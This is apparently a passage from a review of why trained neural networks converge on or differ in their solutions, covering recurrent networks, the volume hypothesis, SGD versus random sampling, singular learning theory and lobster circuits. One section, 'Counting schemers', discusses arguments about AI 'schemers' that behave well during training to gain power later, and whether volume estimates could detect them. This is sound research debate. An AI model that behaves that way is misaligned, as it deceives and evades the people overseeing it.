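In the pulse task, the network has to remember the strength of the first pulse until the second arrives. Some networks store it as a nearly constant state and others as a continuing oscillation. Both methods work at the delays used in training. In the oscillating network that Turner and colleagues examined, the oscillation showed up in the output at longer delays and with stronger pulses.

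Architecture changed the mix of solutions. Some networks used gated recurrent units, which control how much of the old state to keep. In the interval-reproduction task, the most common type of solution among these networks appeared in none of the 400 plain networks. Other types appeared in every architecture tested.

The two studies got different results at least partly because they used different tasks. When Turner and colleagues trained networks on the earlier study's adding task, they too found only differences of degree.

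### What raises or lowers the variety

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested what controls how much the learned solutions vary. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each setting, and stopped each run soon after it reached a fixed error. They then measured how much the networks differed, which they call degeneracy, at three levels.

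To compare behaviour, they doubled the trial length or the delay and calculated the standard deviation of the error across networks. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's activity from one moment to the next, then compared these rules after rotating them into the best alignment. To compare weights, they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between the two sets of weights.

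The table shows how four changes affected the differences between seeds. Huang and Rajan (2026) also summarize the results for feature learning and width. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on the random responses it started with.

| Change | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller differences | Smaller | Larger |
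| Stronger feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| More neurons | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

They made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Networks trained on the harder tasks had more similar dynamics, which supports the contravariance principle that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. Their weights were further apart, but this does not contradict the principle. Networks that learn new features move further from their random starting weights, so the distance between two networks can grow. The distance measure also does not correct for sign flips that leave a tanh network's output unchanged, so it may count two equivalent networks as far apart.

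However, these average distances can shrink because each network moves a little closer to the others, even if the number of distinct algorithms stays the same. The sorting study counts algorithms directly, and there difficulty and capacity had a different effect, changing which algorithm most networks learned. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers from 1 to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers from 1 to 512. For numbers from 1 to 256, widening the embedding from 32 to 80 reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100% to zero, and the two types were equally likely at a width of about 61.

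Making the sorting task harder therefore shifted the odds from one algorithm to the other, and adding width shifted them back. Runs with different seeds are most likely to learn different algorithms when the odds are close to even. Similarly, mixed results between the Clock and the Pizza appear mainly near the boundary between the settings that favour each.

Spare capacity lets networks differ in how many layers they use, but they don't always use as few as they could. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained 50 sorting networks with four attention layers. When all layers started at the same scale, the networks needed two, three or four of them. When the later layers started at half the scale of the first, 14 of the 50 needed only the first.

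What a task leaves unspecified also affects how similar the networks are. Turner and colleagues conjecture that networks agree more when they must give an informative output at every moment. Their three tasks require one only at the end of a trial, so the activity before that can take many forms. The effect of adding an output in Huang and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this, though the extra output also increased the demand on memory.

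Networks trained on the same task can share one part of their solution and differ in another. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms. The loss measured only how much of the output's power lay in the right frequency band. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons. The neurons shared by the three faster rhythms varied from run to run, as did the way the networks switched between these rhythms. Some switches activated different neurons, some shifted the average activity, and some changed the timing between neurons so that their contributions to a rhythm cancelled or added up.

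## Does training favour the solutions that occupy the most weight space?

The scale of the initial weights, the order of the data and the width of a network can all affect how likely it is to learn one algorithm rather than another. The volume hypothesis, one proposed explanation for these odds, holds that most of the weights that fit the training data also work well on new data, and that gradient descent finds such weights simply because they fill so much of the available space. On this view, a network's chance of learning a circuit is proportional to the volume of weight space the circuit occupies, so some circuits are more likely than others, but the learned one needn't be the best.

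Simple functions take up more weight space because some of the weights can change without changing the function. In a ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases, where each of the nine weights is −1, 0 or 1, the function ReLU(x₁) needs only one neuron. If the other two have outgoing weights of zero, their four incoming weights can take any of the allowed values. That gives 3⁴ = 81 settings for each choice of working neuron, or at least 243 in total. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) needs all three neurons, and only the 6 orderings of those neurons produce it. Random weights are therefore at least 40 times as likely to give the first function.

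In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a general result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and that we draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, at random from all those that fit n examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the larger network's error rate on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n. A bound that depended on the total number of weights would have roughly W²D in place of wdWD. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, W²D is 10 million and wdWD is 300,000. The theorem shows that solutions that generalise well can occupy most of the weight space that fits the data, but it doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent.

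### Guessing weights until they fit

If volume alone explains why networks generalise, networks found by guessing weights at random should generalise as well as those trained by gradient descent. In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that had more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified every training image correctly. Guessing is so slow that they could use only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10).

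The classifier could have fit the training images and still got all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that had similar training losses after all weights were rescaled to a standard size. SGD estimates each step from a small batch of examples. It did much better when the comparison wasn't limited to networks with similar losses, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

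Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that the comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large and produce large scores. Once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish, so training stalls with a small margin.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guessing did not improve, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network doesn't change which class gets the highest score. SGD therefore finds solutions that are uncommon among those that fit the images. Widening the networks also improved SGD but not guessing, and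 deepening them made both worse.

Networks found by guessing weights still do far better than chance, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture. It reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

### A million training runs

Average accuracy is a crude comparison because two methods can have the same average and still find different solutions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often each solution appears. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same solution if all 100 answers matched. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers.

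They trained the network a million times with SGD. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates choosing a very wide network's weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. The two methods had 913 sets of answers in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. For the more frequent sets, the two methods' frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

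Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, on film reviews and pictures of clothing, and with variants of SGD such as Adam. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference.

Any two accurate methods would show some of this agreement. Only 166,751 of the 10³⁰ sets of answers contain three errors or fewer, and some images are hard for every network. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are nearly independent. If so, the frequencies will match whenever both methods have similar error rates on each image. Peleg and Hein add that the approximation assumes infinitely wide layers.

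The experiment also compares only input-output behaviour. The two kinds of sorting network would count as one solution by this standard, since both sort lists of the training length perfectly. Agreement on 100 answers therefore does not show whether SGD and random sampling would find the same circuits.

### Does the gap close with more data?

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies training sets of intermediate size, because Peleg and Hein had used very few training images and a more recent study that supported the hypothesis had used many. The networks had weights of only +1 or −1, so measuring volume meant counting networks.

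Guessing weights is impractical with hundreds of images, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds to a penalty that makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits all the combinations equally often, the penalties show how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

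The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of the three architectures. The last column gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
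| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of training data grows. The gap in accuracy does shrink, but it must when both methods approach 100%. The ratio between their error rates falls for images of clothing and rises for images of digits, so it is less clear that random sampling would eventually catch up.

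How well guessing generalises also depends on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from incomplete measurements by writing it as a product of several weight matrices. They proved that, with linear, tanh or sine activations, guessing gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that, with linear activations and suitably normalised weights, guessing gets better with depth, until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout. Madhow and Wang's bound also weakens as W grows, so it could fail to cover a wide enough network.

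### The room around one network

For larger networks, researchers estimate the volume around weights that training has already found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure how far they can move from the trained weights in many random directions before the network's predictions change by a set amount. If the network has N weights and r is the distance in each direction, the volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ. A region that is twice as wide in every direction therefore has 2ᴺ times the volume.

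Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, would land in the region around the trained model with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. Such estimates tend to be too low, because a few very flat directions contribute most of the volume and random directions rarely line up with them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true value.

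They also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network had a smaller local volume than a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same for poisoned networks but the reverse for networks trained on more good data. They compared networks trained on 60 images of digits with networks trained on 60,000, measuring how far each network's weights could move before its loss on the 60 images rose above a threshold. The weights of the networks trained on 60 images could move much further, although these networks did far worse on new images. Fan and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours large regions of weight space, and that more data helps because it shrinks the large regions that generalise badly faster than the small ones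 that generalise well.

Their results for modular arithmetic with p = 97 fit this account less well. With a third of the questions as training data, the local volume shrank steadily between epochs 500 and 5,000, while test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss barely changed. The network therefore moved from a solution that memorised to one that generalised but had a smaller volume. Networks trained on more questions also sometimes had a larger volume than those found by training on fewer.

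Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can add up to a large total volume. Their method measures only one region at a time, and only the part that a straight line from the trained weights can reach. For this task, the volumes also varied about as much between seeds as between amounts of training data. These measurements therefore can't rule out the volume hypothesis, but they show that the volume around a single network is a poor predictor of which solution training will reach.

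### Trading loss for room

A solution that occupies more weight space may have a slightly higher loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how Bayesian sampling trades off the two. Bayesian sampling draws weights at random, but makes each setting less likely the worse it fits the data. It does this by multiplying the setting's starting probability by e⁻ⁿᴸ, where L is the average loss and n is the number of examples. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

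Singular learning theory describes how quickly the volume of weight space around a solution shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. For small c, the volume of the region around the solution where the loss is within c of its minimum is roughly proportional to c^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√c to √c, so λ is ½. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is ¼. If c becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first region shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

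Degeneracy also lowers λ. A loss of w² + a² has a single best point, and the region where the loss is below c is a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. In the network that multiplies its input by 4 through two weights, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve wa = 4. As c shrinks, only the strip's width shrinks, in proportion to √c, so λ is ½. In general, λ is N/2 for a solution with N weights and no degeneracy, and lower for degenerate ones.

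With n examples, the posterior mostly ignores weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The total probability of a region is therefore roughly e⁻ⁿᴸ × (1/n)^λ, where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its learning coefficient is 3 lower.

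| Examples | Cost of A's higher loss (0.001n) | Benefit of A's lower λ (3 log n) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.7 | A |
| 10,000 | 10 | 27.6 | A |
| 31,000 | 31 | 31.0 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 100 | 34.5 | B |

With 1,000 examples, A is about 370 million times as probable as B, although B fits better. B becomes the more probable of the two at around 31,000 examples, because the penalty for A's worse fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while A's advantage from occupying more weight space grows only with the logarithm of that number. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the crossing point is approximate. If the two losses were equal, A would remain more probable however many examples there were.

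Separate runs could therefore converge on the same circuit because it occupies the most weight space, even though another circuit has a lower loss. The circuit they converge on would be optimal by free energy but not by training loss.

### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian rule?

The formula applies to Bayesian sampling, which is a different procedure from gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a case in which the two give similar results. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. With suitable settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates the posterior.

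According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a Bayesian distribution if the batch noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice the noise is stronger in steep directions. Even with the right kind of noise, a training run might take unrealistically long to explore the whole weight space.

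They think real training is unlikely to sample from the posterior, and they defend a weaker claim about basins, the regions from which training moves towards the same low-loss area. They argue that the chance of ending in a basin depends on how much of the starting distribution it covers, regardless of what happens inside it. This would at least be consistent with the results from the sorting networks, where a small change in the scale of the starting weights changed which algorithm training found.

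The recent measurements in transformers don't test this claim directly. Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume of Pythia 31M fell throughout training. The free-energy formula gives a possible reason, since with more data a lower loss can outweigh a smaller volume. But we would expect a model to become harder to find by chance as it learns more, whatever rule training follows. They also found that the volume depended on the permitted change in predictions with an exponent of about N/2, as if the model had no degeneracy. Other researchers have measured learning coefficients well below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their way of measuring volume explains the difference.

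In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used posterior sampling to study a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They sampled weights near the trained ones and measured how changes in each head's contribution to the overall loss correlated with changes in the prediction of particular pieces of text. They then mapped the pieces of text, placing those that depend on the heads in similar ways close together. Word endings, numbers and repeated phrases formed separate areas, and the maps looked similar across four seeds.

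The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore reflects something the four models share. But the sampling starts from weights that gradient descent found, so it can't show whether Bayesian sampling would have found them too.

### Traces of an earlier task

If training sampled from the posterior, a network's earlier training would eventually stop mattering. Mutlu (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*. Each pair of image classifiers started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence.

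In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3% of the test images. Their internal activity differed by 0.14 on average, on a scale where 0 means a match apart from rotation and overall size. When Mutlu extended the shared training from 10,000 to 50,000 steps for five pairs, the difference did not fade and was 0.19 at the end. It also appeared when the two early tasks were upright and rotated digits, which share the same ten labels.

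This is weaker evidence against Bayesian sampling than it may seem, because two independent draws from the same posterior would usually differ too. Mutlu also gives no comparison score for pairs that had the same task order but differed in some other way.

Another test gives better evidence that the order itself matters. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 common steps and trained a new linear classifier on their internal activity, using 50 labelled images per digit. Accuracy was 0.58 points higher on average for the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. When Mutlu repeated the test with five sets of random choices for the new classifiers, the average advantage was 0.50 points, and 15 of the 20 pairs showed it. If training sampled solutions independently of its history, neither order would have a consistent advantage. But with 500 images per digit, the difference shrank to 0.09 points,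 so the networks contained almost the same information after either order.

One possible cause is ReLU neurons that output zero for every input and have stopped learning. Mutlu replaced ReLU with a version that lets a small signal through for negative inputs. After 50,000 steps, the difference in activity was smaller than with ReLU in all five pairs, averaging 0.115 instead of 0.155, but five pairs are too few to be confident about the cause. Weight decay might also erase more of the networks' history. Mutlu trained without it, but it kept Schiffman's modular-addition networks changing after they had solved the task.

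### Counting schemers

AI safety researchers have used the number of possible solutions to argue about what goals advanced AI systems will have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term "schemers" for models that behave well during training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later, whereas a model that values good behaviour for its own sake needs fairly specific goals. More of the possible goals therefore lead to scheming, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

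Carlsmith relied more on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Predictions based on such a count would have been badly wrong in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the possible sets of answers had three errors or fewer, but the average trained network made about two errors.

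Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that this argument counts functions when it should count weight settings or programs. Counting functions treats each one as equally likely, but simple functions take up a much larger share of the possible weight settings or programs. Counting those instead can predict that networks generalise, so the fact that they do doesn't refute this kind of counting argument. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how much of the space of weight settings or programs schemers occupy.

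Schemers could fill more or less weight space than models with the intended goal. A schemer's goal could be very simple, which would leave more weights free. But a schemer also has to work out repeatedly that behaving well serves its goal, and this uses weights that a model with the intended goal could leave free. Counting the possible goals doesn't show which kind of model fills more space, because a million goals that each need very precise weights can together fill less space than one goal that doesn't.

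Even a reliable measurement of how much weight space each solution occupies would predict the outcome of training only to the extent that training favours solutions with more volume. In the experiments with digits, gradient descent and random sampling still differed by 13.5 points at 600 images. Carlsmith's looser argument is less vulnerable to these objections because he claims only that scheming is a serious possibility, but this also means we can't use the argument to estimate how likely scheming is.

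Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates could eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. Their poisoned classifier had a smaller volume than the normal one, even when measured on training data where the two behaved alike. However, its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. The poisoned network began to overfit at that point, so a scheming network that generalises well might never show the drop.

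## Are the alternative solutions equally good?

The volume hypothesis is about how much weight space each solution occupies, not how good each solution is. Circuits that give the same answers can still differ in the size of their weights, how much activity they need and how well they tolerate noise. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) compares solutions on these properties, using a memory task simple enough to analyse exactly.

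A recurrent network receives a brief pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. Its output at other times doesn't matter. The network is linear, and the activity x of its N neurons changes according to

dx/dt = −x + Wx

The −x makes activity fade, and the recurrent weights W feed it back. The pulse sets the starting activity to z times the input weights b, and readout weights c combine the activity into the output. Among the networks that do the task perfectly, Qian and Pehlevan looked for the one with the lowest value of

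total activity + λ × (sum of the squared weights in W and b)

Total activity is the squared activity summed over all neurons and over time, for a pulse of typical size 1. λ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity. The length of the readout c is fixed at 1 because a large enough readout would otherwise allow arbitrarily small activity.

Even a single neuron with recurrent weight w has many perfect solutions. Its activity starts at b and fades at the rate 1 − w, so it gives the right answer after a delay τ whenever b = e^((1 − w)τ). The table compares three of these solutions for τ = 5. The last column is the variance of the answer if random noise of unit strength disturbs the neuron throughout the delay.

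| Recurrent weight | Input weight | Squared weights | Total activity | Noise in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 149 | 148 | **1.0** |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.5 | **13.6** | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | **2.1** | 55 | 4.8 |

With a weight of 0.5, the neuron's activity decays quickly, so it has to start with a signal 12 times too large, but most of the noise decays too. With a weight of 0.99, the activity hardly decays at all, so the neuron can use small weights, but it stays active long after it has given the answer. A weight of 0.9 gives the lowest total activity possible with one neuron.

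### Remembering with less activity

A network with more neurons can use far less activity. Qian and Pehlevan proved that the total activity can't be lower than τ/N, where τ is the delay and N is the number of neurons. For a delay of 5 and 50 neurons, this lower limit is 0.1.

The proof fixes W and defines the cost as the least activity the network needs to deliver the signal to a given readout after a given delay. The reciprocals of this cost, summed over N perpendicular readouts and all delays, come to exactly N. Each reciprocal shrinks as the delay grows, so τ times their sum over the readouts at delay τ can't exceed N. No single reciprocal at that delay can therefore exceed N/τ, which means no cost can be lower than τ/N.

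A long chain of neurons comes close to this bound. Each neuron passes an amplified copy of its activity to the next, and the last one drives the output. The signal starts very small, grows as it moves along the chain, peaks at about time τ and then fades. With strong amplification, the total activity is about πτ/N, or 0.31 for 50 neurons.

Another design uses oscillations at many frequencies that all peak at time τ, much as waves of equal strength add up to a spike at the right answer in modular addition. If the network also amplifies activity along the readout, the total is about 2.3τ/N. So quite different circuits can come within a constant factor of the bound.

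However, chains need large weights. For a chain of m neurons, activity is proportional to τ/m, while the sum of the squared weights is proportional to m³/τ². The best length is then proportional to τ^(3/4)/λ^(1/4), so the penalty on weights, λ, has to fall by a factor of 16 for the best length to double. These exponents are specific to chains, but when Qian and Pehlevan optimised the weights numerically without assuming a chain, the networks also used more directions of activity as the penalty fell.

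At the other extreme, where only the weights matter, the best solution behaves like a single neuron whose recurrent weight approaches 1. Qian and Pehlevan proved that no stable network has smaller weights if the delay is at least 1. The trade-off frontier lies between the two extremes and consists of the networks that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Each value of λ selects a network on this frontier.

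Most of the activity in the low-activity networks lies along the readout, but during the delay the output is most sensitive to directions that carry little activity. A researcher who kept only the most active directions could easily misread these networks, because the discarded directions carry the memory.

### Low activity makes noise worse

The sensitivity of these networks is unavoidable. Let x(t) be the activity at time t for a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) list how much a small nudge to each neuron at that time would change the answer. In a linear network, q(t)·x(t) equals the answer itself, so it is 1 at every moment of the delay. If the activity has a length of 0.1, the sensitivity must have a length of at least 10. Over the whole delay, this gives

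total activity × noise in the answer ≥ τ²

With a delay of 5, any network whose total activity is 0.31 therefore has a noise variance of at least 80, compared with 3.2 for the single neuron with a weight of 0.9. An amplifying chain has a noise variance far above this minimum, because its sensitivity grows exponentially with its length. When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty for noise, activity in the optimised networks stayed well above zero throughout the delay.

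This conflict depends on measuring noise in absolute terms. If the objective is the signal-to-noise ratio, amplifying networks can be the best choice, because they increase the signal as well as the noise.

### Where ordinary training ends up

Ordinary training on this task minimises only the error at time τ. Qian and Pehlevan showed that when gradient descent starts from small weights, the input, recurrent and readout weights quickly line up along one direction. The network then behaves like a single neuron with weights b, w and c. If b and c start equal, they stay equal, and w stays close to τb²/2.

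For delays longer than 2, this relation gives a recurrent weight above 1. With a delay of 5, for example, training ends with w at about 1.15 and both other weights at about 0.68. The signal grows during the delay and keeps growing afterwards. If the experimenter caps w at 1 to keep the network stable, all three weights end at 1, which is the stable solution with the smallest weights.

The capped network is optimal when measured by weight size but very poor when measured by total activity, which is infinite because its signal never fades. Even if we count only activity during the delay, its total is 5, about 16 times the total for the 50-neuron chain.

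Qian and Pehlevan found a similar conflict in networks of 80 tanh neurons that had to remember either +1 or −1. When training penalized weights heavily, the networks stored each value as a stable resting point, as networks usually do after ordinary training. Once the penalty on activity was large enough, the resting points disappeared, and activity changed over time, peaking only while the network had to give its answer. The networks with less activity were again more sensitive to noise, although the exact inequality holds only for linear networks.

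Qian and Pehlevan also asked which part of the frontier best matches a brain. They used recordings from the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue through a delay and respond after a "go" signal. They trained networks to reproduce one summary of the recorded activity, then tested whether the networks predicted the period after the signal. When training penalized weights very heavily, the networks' output failed to fade as it did in the mice. When training penalized activity very heavily, the output faded too quickly. Networks between these extremes predicted the recordings best, though they needed noise during training to hold the choice when the "go" signal came late. Other circuits might fit too, because the networks were matched to only one summary of the activity. But the result gives a reason to doubt that brains settle on the same solution as networks with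 minimal weights.

### Solutions that ordinary seeds miss

If training always lands in the same part of the solution space, training with more random seeds won't reveal solutions elsewhere. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, an earlier paper by Qian and Pehlevan, describes a way to search for them. They first train a reference network as usual. They then train a second network on the same task, with a penalty that increases with how well a linear function of its activity predicts the reference network's activity. They penalize a third network for resembling either of the first two.

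The penalty ignores the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it. It measures how well the new network predicts the reference network. If it measured the reverse, the new network could keep the usual solution and avoid the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity.

For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. Within each task, the ordinary networks learned essentially the same solution, while the penalised networks did not.

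| Task | Usual solution | Alternative networks | Where an alternative did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a running total of whichever of two signals a cue selects | Two lines of resting points, one for each cue | Oscillations whose shape depends on the cue | Very noisy signals |
| Report the latest signal on each of three channels | Eight stable resting points | Oscillations driven by unstable resting points | High noise |
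| Report an angle after a wait | A ring of resting points | Activity that rotates during the wait | High noise with a brief look and a long wait |

Under the conditions used in training, the ordinary networks usually performed better. On the three-channel task, the alternatives made small but visible errors in their output. These errors don't prove that the alternatives' mechanism is worse, because the penalty traded off against accuracy during training.

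The alternatives' advantages off-distribution are also uncertain. They did only moderately better on the first two tasks. On the angle task, one clearly beat the ordinary networks on the hardest trials but did clearly worse when the wait was short. The other never did better than the ordinary networks and seems simply to have learned the task less well. Each alternative was also a single network compared with 40 ordinary ones, so some of the differences may be specific to that run. The results do establish that networks trained from 40 seeds can reach the same solution even when other workable solutions exist, and that the ranking of solutions can change with the amount of noise.

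### Twenty million lobster circuits

Biologists have spent much longer testing whether different solutions are equally good, using a small circuit that moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven connections between them. They created 20,250,000 circuits by combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each connection, ranging from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron.

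The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the model circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 were within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven connections covered the full range of strengths. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

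The normal range is fairly wide, so these circuits did not all behave the same way. Prinz and colleagues picked three of them, with fast, medium and slow rhythms. For each one, they collected the circuits that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and most connections still varied in strength over the full range.

A simulation can't show that circuits in real animals differ in this way. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of models can settle how nervous systems are built. But experiments have also found large differences between animals. Many of the properties that matter for the circuit vary two- to sixfold, according to Marder (2018) in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*.

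### Heating the circuit until it fails

If circuits with different properties behave alike only under normal conditions, a strong enough disturbance should make them behave differently. Heat is a useful test because it speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) removed the circuit from 32 crabs and warmed it in steps from 7°C to as much as 31°C. Between 7°C and 23°C, temperatures that crabs experience in the wild, the rhythm sped up about fourfold, but the relative timing of the neurons hardly changed.

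Above 23°C, the circuits began to behave differently from one another. A few kept a regular rhythm even at 31°C. In others, one neuron fell silent while the rest continued, or the rhythm came and went, or it stopped. Tang and colleagues used only circuits that recovered once cooled, so permanent heat damage can't explain the failures. When they heated one circuit to 31°C twice, it failed in nearly the same way both times, which suggests that how a circuit fails depends on the individual circuit.

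The temperature the crabs had lived at also mattered. They had spent at least three weeks in water at 7, 11 or 19°C. Between 7 and 23°C, the circuits from all three groups had nearly the same rhythm, but at 31°C those from the coldest water were the least regular. A long stay in warm water therefore seems to make the circuit more tolerant of heat, although the difference doesn't show at ordinary temperatures.

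Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found similar variety in just the neurons that set the pace. They isolated these neurons from 14 crabs and heated them to 31°C. Seven preparations stopped, three sped up throughout, and four levelled off or slowed down.

Neither experiment measured the underlying properties of each circuit, so the evidence that these properties differed is that the circuits failed in different ways. Rinberg and colleagues tested this link in a mathematical model of the pacemaker. Versions of the model that behaved very similarly at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures, and their exact settings at 11°C determined how they failed.

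Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, tested combined stresses by heating the circuit in normal, acidic and alkaline fluid. The rhythms showed few obvious differences until shortly before they failed, but they failed at lower temperatures when the acidity or alkalinity was extreme. A circuit can therefore tolerate less heat when it is also under another stress.

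Whether two circuits seem equally good also depends on which disturbance is tested. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) compared two circuits in crabs that produce similar chewing rhythms using different cells and connections. A hormone made the rhythms differ, even though it activated the same current in the same neuron in both circuits. Input from a sensory neuron acted through different connections in each circuit but affected both rhythms similarly. Testing only the sensory input would have made the two circuits look equivalent.

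The mechanism behind a rhythm may change even when the rhythm survives a disturbance. In the models in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020), the rhythm persists over a range of temperatures while the contributions of the electrical currents that produce it gradually shift.

### Equal scores on the usual test

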